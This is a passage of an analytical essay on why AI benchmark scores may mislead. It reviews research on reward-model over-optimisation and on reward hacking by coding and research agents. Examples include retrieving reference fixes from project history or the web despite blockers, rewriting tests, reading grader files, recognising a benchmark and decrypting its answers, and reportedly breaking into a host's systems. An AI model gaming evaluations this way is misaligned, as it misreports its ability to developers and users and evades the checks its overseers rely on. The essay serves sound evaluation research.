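For example, if the standard deviation is 10 points for models' abilities and 5 points for noise, 80% of a lead over the average model reflects ability. If the models converge until the standard deviation of their abilities is 2 points, while the noise stays the same, that share falls to 14%. Convergence can therefore make differences at the top of a leaderboard mostly noise even if cheating does not increase.

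In this simple case, a higher score still means a higher expected ability. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) considers noise with a different distribution. If very large errors are common enough, and more common than very large values of the goal, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. The result doesn't apply directly to benchmarks, because a score can't exceed 100%, which limits the error. But an exploit that works on every item produces a rare, very large error, and a model that finds one could easily rank first.

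Extremal Goodhart occurs when a relationship that people observed under ordinary conditions fails at the extremes. The cause may be a simplification that works only within the range where people tested it, or a real change in how things behave. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low when the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and warns that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. The idea that benchmarks fail near the top is largely a claim about extremal Goodhart. Scores tracked ability for models that could only read an issue and return a patch, but that is weak evidence that they also track ability for agents that can search the internet and edit files.

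The other two mechanisms depend less on extremes. In causal Goodhart, someone changes the proxy without advancing the goal, like a teacher who alters grades. In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the proxy, as the contractors in Texarkana did when they taught the test answers. Neither requires a high score. A model or developer that can tamper with the scoring can do so even when the score would otherwise be 10%.

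### Experiments on over-optimised rewards

Researchers studied these effects in training before they became a prominent problem in benchmarks. AI companies often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when training goes too far in raising the reward model's score, which is only a proxy for what people prefer. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and defined this "gold" reward as the true goal. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its judgements and serve as the proxies.

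They then optimised language models against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the experimenters keep the one with the highest proxy reward. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes by trial and error to earn more proxy reward. The team measured how far each had moved from the original model's answers by a distance d, the square root of a statistical measure called the KL divergence. For best-of-n sampling, the results fitted this formula:

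gold reward = d(α − βd)

The gold reward rises at rate α at first, but its slope, α − 2βd, falls as d increases, so the reward peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance, the gain is gone, and further optimisation makes the answers worse than they were at the start. The formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), also rises and then falls. The team proposed the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then used it to accurately predict the results for up to 60,000, although this 60-fold increase raised d only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

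Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, since heavy optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they stayed useful under more optimisation. The curve supports the idea that a proxy can be useful at first and harmful later, but "later" here means after more optimisation of a language model whose initial ability is fixed. When Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the gold reward peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. The larger model did not over-optimise more, which counts against the idea that shortcuts matter more as models improve. However, they tested only two sizes and considered both models too weak to manipulate the proxy actively. They warned that the formulas might not hold for models that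 could.

Later work found that more data lets developers optimise further before the proxy misleads them, but with steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

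Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran the early experiment closest to testing whether shortcuts increase with capability, in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin treatment and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and compared agents of different capability, which they varied mostly by changing the size of the neural networks. With five of the nine proxies, more capable agents earned a lower true reward, and with four of those five, their behaviour changed suddenly at some threshold.

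In one traffic simulation, the true goal was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Small networks let the cars they controlled merge onto a highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to stop those cars on the ramp. Most of the cars were already on the highway, so the average speed rose, but the cars stuck on the ramp made the average commute much longer.

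Tests of only the smaller networks would not have predicted this. Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward would not have been much of a safeguard either, since Pan and colleagues found it to be positive in most cases, including some where agents gamed the proxy. But four of the nine flawed proxies caused no such harm, so a flaw in the proxy is not enough to make capable agents worse. In Riverraid, for example, larger networks flew better and earned more of both rewards, although some agents found a bug that kept the plane frozen in safety at the start.

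Experiments with language models have since given mixed support to the idea of a threshold. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters gamed its reward in only 8% of cases, and that, in this environment, gaming became visible only in models that could also predict what the flawed checker would accept. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) followed agents through series of games with a built-in exploit. The agents often needed several games to discover the exploit, but after using it once they almost always used it again. Such a discovery could make h jump, as it does in the late step of the invented example.

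The results of *SpecBench* (2026) suggest the opposite. Coding agents could see one set of tests but not a second set, which checked whether the parts of the program worked together. Strong and weak models both came close to full marks on the visible tests, but the weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. In terms of the formula, h was already close to 1 in the weaker models. The inflation shrank as ability rose, as we would expect if h stays constant.

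However, the overall rate of gaming, (1 − G)h, can fall while h stays the same or rises, if stronger models take shortcuts only on items they can't solve. *EvilGenie* (2025), another test of coding agents, found no significant trend in gaming over time, but could not rule out that gaming had moved to harder tasks without becoming less common on them. To test whether shortcuts are rising, evaluators need to know how often models game the items they would otherwise fail.

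Capability alone does not determine h either. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), models trained to reason through reinforcement learning exploited the tasks more often than other models, and their exploit rate rose more steeply as tasks got longer. Some models trained for public use had rates near zero. If developers can lower h through training, it need not rise with each generation.

### One model against a proxy, a whole field against a benchmark

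These results may carry over only partly to benchmarks. Gao and colleagues pushed a single model away from its starting point, and the true quality of its answers eventually fell. Benchmarks are used to test many models, and each new generation usually starts out more capable because companies also want to please customers. A model that learns to look up answers doesn't have to become worse at anything, but its score may rise faster than its ability. On a benchmark, G would then rise slowly or level off while S kept rising.

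The experimenters could also measure the gold reward and stop when it peaked. Benchmark users have no second measurement like this unless someone builds a new test set or reruns the test without shortcuts.

New test sets for two older benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, suggest that heavy use and high scores are not enough to ruin a benchmark. Both are collections of labelled photographs on which researchers had compared image classifiers for years. Such long use invites overfitting, where developers choose whatever happens to work on the particular test images. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) recounts that accuracy on freshly collected images fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet. Small differences between the old and new images accounted for most of the drop, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) points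 out that newer models did better on the new images too, although their developers had had more time to adapt to the old ones.

*The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, concludes that benchmarks in the ImageNet era ranked models reliably, though the accuracy figures often failed to carry over to other data. It also explains why language models may be different. Researchers in the ImageNet era knew what each model had trained on. Developers now train on huge collections of web pages, so a worse model may rank higher because it has seen more material that resembles the test. The essay suggests training every model on the same practice material before comparing them. Image classifiers also could not use exploits, since they only received a picture and returned a label.

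A statistical effect may explain why repeated use did so little harm. Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which announces a new result only when it clearly beats the previous best. Developers then learn little from small, lucky improvements, so they have less to overfit to. Blum and Hardt argued that researchers who respond mainly to convincing new records behave as if they were using the Ladder.

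Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, doubt that this protection extends to benchmarks with many separate scores. On these benchmarks, a model can be the best at coding, at safety or at some weighted mixture, so records are much more frequent, and each one reveals something about the hidden items. For a single ranking, the number of test items needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. With a modest number of criteria, the number of items needed grows with the square root of submissions in the worst case. For 10,000 submissions, the logarithm is about 9 and the square root is 100, though constant factors also matter.

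Allouah and Duchi demonstrated the weakness with an artificial attack on four language-model benchmarks. They submitted thousands of programs that sent each question to one of two existing models at random, then combined the programs according to the feedback. When the leaderboard showed task-by-task results for any program that no earlier one had beaten on every task, an average of 95% of trials produced a false winner, which ranked first on the test items but not on a held-out set. When the leaderboard showed only new overall records, about 49% did. They leave open how often ordinary development has this effect. In their analysis, the risk grows with the number of submissions, which may build up on an old benchmark even if its best score is still low.

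### The simplest way to raise the score

Shashwat Goel, who writes as shash42, argues that a benchmark measures the simplest way for developers and models to improve scores on it, whatever ability its name refers to. He suggests that benchmark makers imagine training a model on many similar items until it scores 90%, then ask what that model still couldn't do.

One of shash42's examples is PostTrainBench, which tests whether AI agents can automate part of AI research. An agent has ten hours, one graphics processor and access to the web to improve a small language model. Within those limits, the most promising strategy is to find worked answers from a stronger model and train the small one to imitate them. He reports that the two leading agents at the time, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM 5.2, did this in most runs. A large part of the score therefore depends on finding the best recent model to copy.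 This would not help a company trying to improve on the strongest model in the world, which is the situation the benchmark's readers care about.

A shortcut that no model uses at launch can still do harm once developers start to optimise for the benchmark. Goel adds that the harm can extend beyond the leaderboard, because researchers also use benchmarks to decide which training methods work and may adopt one that is merely better at finding the shortcut. He recommends trying to optimise for the benchmark before releasing it, for example by training a small model on the items or asking a coding agent to look for ways around them.

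The argument is persuasive about the direction of the pressure, but it doesn't imply that the pressure is decisive only near the top. According to the formula for dS, raising h by one percentage point adds 0.7 points to the score when G is 30%, but only 0.05 points when G is 95%. A shortcut that is easy from the start therefore raises the score most at the start. For shortcuts to become the easiest way to raise the score only later, either honest progress must get harder faster than the gain from shortcuts shrinks, or weaker models must be unable to find or use the shortcuts.

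## When do models find the shortcuts?

A weaker model may fail to use a shortcut because it lacks the skill or because its training has never rewarded it for trying. Further training can change both, and some tasks make shortcuts easier to find or make models more likely to try them. Any of these factors could raise h, the share of otherwise failed items that a model passes by a shortcut.

### Two training runs that learned to look up answers

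Alibaba's Qwen team saw such a rise while training a coding model by reinforcement learning on tasks much like those in SWE-bench (*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, 2026). The team knew that agents might find the original fix in the project's stored history, so it removed later versions and the links to the online copy. Later in training, agents found new ways to retrieve the history from the internet.

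The team could not cut off internet access, because agents need it to install software and read documentation. Instead, it added a blocker that rejects attempts to download a project's code and tells the agent that such attempts are prohibited. The team then compared scores on SWE-bench Verified during training, with and without the blocker. Without it, the agent learned to retrieve the original repairs "as model capability increases". When the team read the agent's logs from training with the blocker, it found that the cheating had effectively stopped. The agent also learned to work for longer, increasing its average from 50 turns per task to 130.

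In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) treats the same curves as evidence that training reinforces successful cheating. The curves fit both explanations, because an agent late in training is a better programmer and has also collected more reward from any exploit it has come across.

One Monday, staff at Poolside, a company that builds coding models, found that its Laguna M.1 model had gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro over a weekend of training. Its new score of about 64% was enough to top the leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models. Adams, Patankar and Martin write in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the jump looked suspicious because scores on other benchmarks had not moved. The test environments still contained each project's later history, and the agent had learned to search it for the reference solution.

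If the 20% means percentage points, the run started at about 44%. If it also used no shortcuts before the weekend and its real ability stayed the same, h rose from 0 to about 36% in two or three days.

Even with the history removed, agents looked for the solutions on GitHub, and when Poolside blocked GitHub, they tried web archives and collections of published software. Adams and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' agents. They also found an agent that had come across a program for a related problem and taken ideas from it without copying, which they were reluctant to call cheating. Professional programmers do this all the time, so estimates of how often models cheat depend partly on what the evaluators count as cheating.

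### Gradual learning, sudden use

The change at Poolside looked sudden, but a model may learn a lot about a scoring system before it starts to exploit it. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang trained a coding model with 14 billion parameters on incomplete tests that it could also manipulate. They measured its real performance with a complete set of tests that did not affect the reward. The model's score on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while its score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 of training and then fell to 0.12. Exploits became common only in the last sixty steps, when they rose to about 65% of the model's answers.

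At regular points in training, the researchers also showed the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one solved its task, whether it would pass the incomplete tests, and why it would pass if it was wrong. The model first got better at judging correctness, then at predicting test results, and then at reasoning about exploits. All three improved before exploits became frequent. High scores on these questions predicted later cheating even when the model still rarely cheated.

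When the researchers rewarded real performance, the model mostly stopped using exploits. It could still reason about them, though, and quickly went back to them when the flawed reward returned.

Sometimes a model tries to cheat before it has the skill to succeed. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), Wu and Tang trained two small models on programming problems whose tests the models could alter. For about the first ten training steps, the models tried to rewrite the tests and failed. They then went back to solving the problems, with little success. From about step 25, they found a simpler way to make the tests pass and soon relied mostly on it. All five runs of each model followed this pattern.

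Exactly when a model will switch to exploits is hard to predict from how it behaves at the start. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) collected 325 training runs in which models with 0.6 or 4 billion parameters solved programming problems. In some runs, the model could replace the tests with its own, and in others it could write out the answers to the examples it had seen. The paper defines the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the model's attempts were exploits. Some models that cheated more often before training reached this point later than models that had hardly cheated.

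The onset also varied a lot by chance. When Deng and colleagues used five runs to predict the median onset in five more runs with identical settings, the average error was 23.5%. Their simulator, trained on ten runs of the smaller model, had an error of 11.3%.

Some training choices consistently affected how early models started cheating. Models that made more attempts at each problem tended to start earlier, probably because they had more chances to find a rare exploit and be rewarded for it. Models also started earlier when the easy problems came first. The researchers suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for the end, when exploits have little competition because honest solutions are rare. Four problem orders they designed using the simulator delayed the onset of cheating by an average of 96.6% compared with four ordinary orders. Developers can therefore delay cheating considerably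 without removing the loophole.

### Does the habit survive training?

Benchmark users usually test finished models, which may no longer have access to the loopholes they met in training. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* therefore tests whether models take shortcuts in new tasks. Its author, Kunvar Thaman, gave 13 models jobs such as cleaning data, searching server logs and speeding up programs. Every job had an honest solution, but a model could also take a shortcut, such as skipping a required check or reading a file intended for the grader.

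Thaman's most informative comparison is between two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that share an architecture and initial training. DeepSeek-V3 then learned mainly from worked examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning. V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). The intervals don't overlap, and the gap was at least 11 percentage points in each of the four kinds of job. But all of the models' later training differed, so Thaman does not claim to have isolated the effect of reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of failures in AI evaluation, calls the result suggestive evidence about one model family.

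*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four more pairs of open models, before and after reinforcement learning taught them to reason at length, in eight settings. Five of the settings did not involve coding. In one of those five, a customer-service agent could improve its ratings by sending the feedback link only to friendly customers. Exploits also became more common in all four of these pairs, by between 32% and 170%. The smallest increase came from a pair in which the earlier model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning.

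On average, exploit rates rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. This would be expected if models carry over habits from training, since developers rely heavily on coding and mathematics problems for this kind of training. But before the extra training, some models had struggled to make any progress in the more complicated settings, so they couldn't have cheated there even if inclined to. Part of the increase may therefore come from greater skill.

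Reinforcement learning doesn't always leave a model with a high exploit rate, though. Anthropic also used it in training Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and neither model used any exploits on Thaman's standard tasks. Thaman suggests that broader training for safe and helpful behaviour suppresses exploit use, at least on easier tasks.

### When the model can see how it will be scored

A model can use exploits far more often on one benchmark than on another. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 on two sets of tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* reported in June 2025 that o3 used exploits in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, which consists largely of software tasks. Exploits were more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, or about 30% of runs. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually cheated in every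 run.

RE-Bench let the model read the entire scoring function. METR suggests that this made the scoring easier to bypass and may also have given the model the idea. In one task, o3 was supposed to write a fast program, but it found the correct answer the scorer had already calculated and returned that instead.

Visible scoring may not explain the whole difference. METR notes that the RE-Bench tasks may also be harder and that it ran them with different agent software. It also searched for exploits differently. On HCAST, it relied on another AI model to flag suspicious runs for human review. On RE-Bench, it inspected unusually high scores and then read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had found cheating. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, they found five exploits in total, and the AI monitor caught four of them. Even if the monitor missed half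 of o3's exploits on HCAST, the rate on RE-Bench would still be more than 20 times higher.

The cheating did not come from a misunderstanding of the task. When METR asked o3 whether one of its plans matched the user's intentions, it answered "no" ten times out of ten. METR also tried adding instructions to a RE-Bench task and counted how often o3's first response included a plan to cheat. Rogero reproduces the results:

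| Addition to the task | Responses with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to use only methods that the designer likely intended | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to reward hack | 70% |
| An explanation that the work will help Alzheimer's research, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

METR ran each version only 20 times, so chance could easily explain these differences. Other researchers have had more success with instructions. In the games of *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, telling five models not to cheat reduced each model's exploit rate, though not to zero. Poolside saw a similar partial improvement. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that prohibitions during reinforcement learning delayed and reduced cheating in all four models tested, but did not prevent it. The instructions in that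 study described the exploits, so the models did not have to discover them.

Thaman's experiments separate the effect of the environment from that of the task. He gave the models the same jobs in a hardened environment, which protected the scoring files, restricted access to other files and checked each step more strictly. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Protecting the scoring alone reduced exploits by 41.5%, and restricting file access alone reduced them by 36.9%. The success rate hardly changed, at 83.2% before and 82.8% after, so the exploits had added very little to the models' scores. (Thaman's grader recalculates the results itself, so an agent that makes up its results gets no credit for them.)

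### Harder tasks

Thaman also made a hard version of each task, with more data, less time and more misleading material, but the same available exploits. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 actions on the hard versions and 12 on the standard ones.

| Model | Exploit rate on standard tasks | Exploit rate on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
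| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| Average of all 13 models | 4.6% | 9.2% |

All 13 models cheated more on the hard versions, and the average cheating rate doubled. For models that started near zero, such as Claude Opus 4.5, the increases are too small to be statistically significant. But increases in all 13 models are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

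When Thaman linked tasks into longer chains, the exploit rate rose sharply at the fifth step. Agents can check their own work on the earlier steps, but the fifth is the first that the grader checks against hidden data, so an agent can't be sure that an honest attempt will pass. Thaman thinks this uncertainty makes shortcuts more attractive. Hiding the scoring makes it harder to manipulate, but if Thaman is right, it may also give models more reason to look for a way around it.

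*Hack-Verifiable Environments* supports the link between difficulty and exploits. The researchers tested five models on three puzzles, each with five levels of difficulty. In the word game Wordle, for example, harder levels allowed fewer guesses. Each model ran ten times at every level, and in most combinations of model and puzzle, the exploit rate rose steadily with difficulty.

Harder problems can also reduce cheating when the exploit itself takes skill. In two of the coding settings from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, one test for each problem expects a wrong answer. A model counts as cheating if its program passes every test, including the faulty one. The version with easy problems produced some of the highest exploit rates in the study. Cheating is more difficult on hard problems because the program must still pass all the other tests.

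Giving models more time to think had only a weak effect on how often they cheated. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared low and high reasoning effort, which for some models meant 2,480 and 16,000 tokens (pieces of text). All six models cheated more at high effort, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Two Claude models cheated as much or more with no reasoning at all.

A low exploit rate on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Rogero cites METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, a coding benchmark, using elaborate methods to try to extract the grading material from the testing software. The previous version, Opus 4.5, had cheated in none of Thaman's standard tasks and only 1.2% of his hard ones. The two models differ, but a gap this large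 is probably due in large part to the tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found similar contrasts within single models. For example, GLM-5.1 read a hidden answer file in 10% of its runs but read its opponent's secret instructions in 60%.

The effect of difficulty matters near the top of a benchmark because the items a strong model still fails are mostly the hardest for it. If a model cheats more on hard items, h can rise with its score even if its general tendency to cheat stays the same.

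### Models that identify the benchmark

Difficulty also contributed to an unusual case on BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests whether models can find obscure information on the web. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* summarises Anthropic's March 2026 analysis. On two of the 1,266 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, identified the benchmark and obtained the protected answers. In one case, it had already read about 30 million tokens and made hundreds of unsuccessful searches. It tried the same strategy on 16 other tasks but ran into technical obstacles. Anthropic had not restricted how the model could search and does not consider the behaviour a security problem.

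The attempts made little difference to the score. In a setup where several agents worked together, Anthropic flagged 11 answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. When it removed the leaked answers and reran those tasks, the model still got 8 of them right, so its score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Unintended solutions occurred in 0.87% of tasks with several agents and 0.24% with one. More searching gives a model more opportunities to find a shortcut, much as more attempts per problem made cheating start earlier in *SimHack*.

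OpenAI (2026) disclosed a much more serious incident in July 2026, in which models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark.

### What predicts discovery best?

Among strong models, capability alone is a poor predictor of which ones cheat, even though these cases involve very capable models. On Thaman's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 88.5% of the time without using any exploits, while o3 succeeded 87.9% of the time with an exploit rate of 11.8%. Across all 13 models, the correlation between success and cheating is about 0.26 and not statistically significant. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, the correlation between how often a model wins honestly and how often it cheats is about 0.33 across 12 models, but falls to 0.08 without the weakest model, Gemma 4.

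Other comparisons conflict even on whether more capable models cheat more or less. NIST, the US standards agency, cites a study with deliberately impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more. Rogero points out that Claude models were an exception, and that the coding company Cursor found a similar overall trend, with OpenAI's models as the exception. *SpecBench* found less cheating in stronger models. *EvalSafetyGap* declines to draw any general conclusion about scale from comparisons between models.

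Capability matters more for whether an attempt to cheat succeeds than for whether a model makes one. The small models in Wu and Tang's experiment tried to cheat before they knew how, and even Opus 4.6 succeeded in only 2 of its 18 attempts to obtain BrowseComp's answers. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' study of weaker models showed that a model needs some minimum skill to carry out an exploit at all. Above that minimum, its training and its opportunities to cheat appear to matter more than its capability.

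The largest differences come from reinforcement learning and from access to the scoring or the answers. R1-Zero's exploit rate was 23 times V3's, and o3's was more than 43 times higher on RE-Bench than on HCAST. Both comparisons changed more than one thing, but the four other pairs of models support the effect of reinforcement learning, and Thaman's hardened environment supports the effect of access. Doubling the amount of honest work only doubled the average exploit rate, so difficulty seems to have a weaker but more consistent influence. These comparisons can't establish an exact ranking, because the researchers used different tasks and made changes of different sizes.

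During training, a model can learn gradually how an exploit works, but its use of the exploit often spreads quickly once the exploit starts to earn rewards. Evaluators who see only the finished model's score may miss the gradual learning. The premise that h rises is therefore plausible for models that continue to train against flawed rewards, but the rise doesn't have to come near the top of a benchmark. At Poolside, it apparently began at a score of about 44%.

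## What is left to gain on a nearly solved benchmark?

Strong models still fail some items because the items are hard, and models tend to take more shortcuts on hard items. Other failures come from broken items, which make up a growing share of the remaining failures as models solve more of the ordinary items.

Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 500 items are broken and no model can pass them by ability. A model that solves 20% of the 450 sound items fails 410 items in total, and 12% of those are broken. A model that solves 98% of the sound items has only nine of them left to gain. It fails 59 items in total, and 85% of those are broken.

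### Images that every classifier gets wrong

Researchers can measure this effect on ImageNet, the old photograph benchmark, because people have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, checked how many of the images that various classifiers got wrong also had wrong official labels. A label counted as wrong if the more recent relabelling did not include the kind of object it named.

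| Images | Share of the benchmark | Wrong labels among them |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 100% | 11.1% |
| Those that one older classifier, ResNet-50, gets wrong | about 25% | 28% |
| Those that four chosen models all get wrong | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| Those that 66 classifiers all get wrong | 3.8% | 61% |

Another 26% of the images in the last row have a correct label but show several labelled objects, so a classifier may have named a different one. Only 11% are correctly labelled pictures of a single object that no classifier could name, which is what people usually mean by a hard image.

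The share of wrong labels rises steeply under both relabellings, though the exact figures differ. The earlier relabelling puts the share in the last row at 69%, and for 14% of all images the two relabellings differ on whether the label is right.

Guo's figures also imply that only about 21% of the mislabelled images were failed by all 66 classifiers, compared with less than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. For the other 79% of mislabelled images, at least one classifier gave the wrong answer that matched the label. It may have made the same mistake as the person who labelled the image, or learned such mistakes from its training images. Models can therefore pass some broken items, which matters when estimating a ceiling.

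### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. It selected 138 of the 500 items that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each item, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

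The reviewers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 items:

| Finding | Share of audited items | Number of items |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require details that a correct repair doesn't need | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other flaws | 5.1% | 7 |
| No serious flaw found | 40.6% | 56 |

One item with narrow tests comes from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The user asks for diagrams that show the types of data a program uses. The original programmer wrote a helper function for this, and the hidden tests load that function by name. The name isn't in the description, so a model can produce the diagrams the user wanted and still fail.

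An item from SymPy, a mathematics package, has tests that check for more than its description asks. The original pull request fixed three separate problems in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The description covers only one, a missing root of zero, but the tests check all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the described problem and then failed the tests for the other two.

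All of these items had passed the strict 2024 screening. Narrow tests may be easy to miss because they look reasonable next to the gold patch, which always passes them. After the audit, OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. However, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) later repaired or retired 480 of Pro's 731 public items.

### Where is the ceiling?

The audit found about 82 flawed items. If no model can pass them by ability alone, the highest attainable score is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best model at the time scored 80.9%, so it would have had only 2.7 points left to gain, or about 13 items, rather than the apparent 19.1 points.

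That calculation assumes the best model passed none of the flawed items. If it passed some of them, it must have failed more of the sound ones, so it had more than 2.7 points left to gain on those.

The ceiling is also uncertain. OpenAI describes the flawed items as "extremely difficult or impossible", so a very good programmer might pass some of them, for example by guessing the name that the project's own programmers would have chosen, and that would raise the ceiling. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 items. Few of them are likely to have tests that reject most correct work, since o3 solved them consistently, but o3 may have passed some that do by remembering the answer, and each of those would lower the ceiling.

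Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated a much lower error rate. It found 14 invalid items and extrapolated to the 80 that no model in its comparison had solved, which gave an error rate of 6% for the whole benchmark. Including items that only one or two of five submissions had solved raised the estimate to 10%. Epoch AI settled on a range of 5% to 10%, which puts the ceiling between 90% and 95%. It said a looser standard for judging items could put the rate closer to 5%, so part of its disagreement with OpenAI may come from how much guesswork each group allowed in a fair item.

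Models soon scored above 84%. In spring 2026, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, averaged over five trials. In June, it reported 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5, which means the model failed only about 22 items per trial. Even if all of those failures were among the 82 flawed items, the model passed about 60 items that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible.

So a model can score above 84%. If Mythos 5 passed the flawed items from memory, 84% may still have been close to the limit for a model that works only from the description. But if it used the surrounding code to infer what the tests would require, OpenAI's reviewers set the limit too low.

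### What models remember

OpenAI had already seen its own GPT-5.2 solve 31 items that the reviewers had judged almost impossible, including the Django item whose required parameter the model recalled. If memory accounted for all 31, it added 6.2 points to the model's score, slightly more than the whole field had gained in the previous six months. But OpenAI published the model's reasoning for only one of them, so memory could have contributed much less.

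To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every item in the benchmark. GPT-5 could see the gold patch and had 15 turns to find questions that would expose contamination. Other models then rated how much contamination each answer showed and whether GPT-5's questions had included too much information. OpenAI's staff reviewed the strongest cases by hand.

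All three models reproduced parts of some items or their repairs. GPT-5.2, given a fragment of one description, named the function the repair had changed and the exact condition it had added. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word and named the file and function it came from. These are convincing signs that the models were trained on the repairs. However, OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so they don't show how many items each model has memorized or how often it uses memorized material when solving a task.

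*The SWE-bench Illusion*, a 2025 study cited by Rajan (2026) in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, found signs of memorization without asking models for the repair. Models had to name the faulty file from the issue, without seeing the code. The best models were right 76% of the time on the benchmark's projects, compared with 53% on projects outside it. Familiarity with well-known projects could account for part of the difference, since a model can know where a project keeps its files without having seen a particular repair.

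Remembering the answer helps most on items that *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) calls underspecified, where some necessary information appears only in the patches. A strong model would probably solve a well-described item anyway, so memory adds little there.

The table below illustrates this for a benchmark like Verified, with 418 sound items and 82 flawed ones. It assumes that models can't pass flawed items through ability and that they have memorized the answers to 30% of the items they would otherwise fail.

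| Sound items passed by ability | Sound items added by memory | Flawed items added by memory | Flawed items' share of the gain from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 88 | 25 | 22% |
| 90% | 13 | 25 | 66% |
| 97% | 4 | 25 | 87% |

The inflation would shrink towards zero as models approached a perfect score, but the flawed items keep it from ever falling below about 5 points.

Flawed items can also change the ranking. If two models both solve 97% of the sound items, but one has memorized the answers to half of the flawed items and the other to a tenth, their scores differ by more than 6 points. To gain as much through ability, a model would need to solve about 33 more sound items, but only about 13 are left. Flawed items therefore let shortcuts keep affecting rankings near the top, even if models become no more likely to use them.

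### Could memory explain the scores above 90%?

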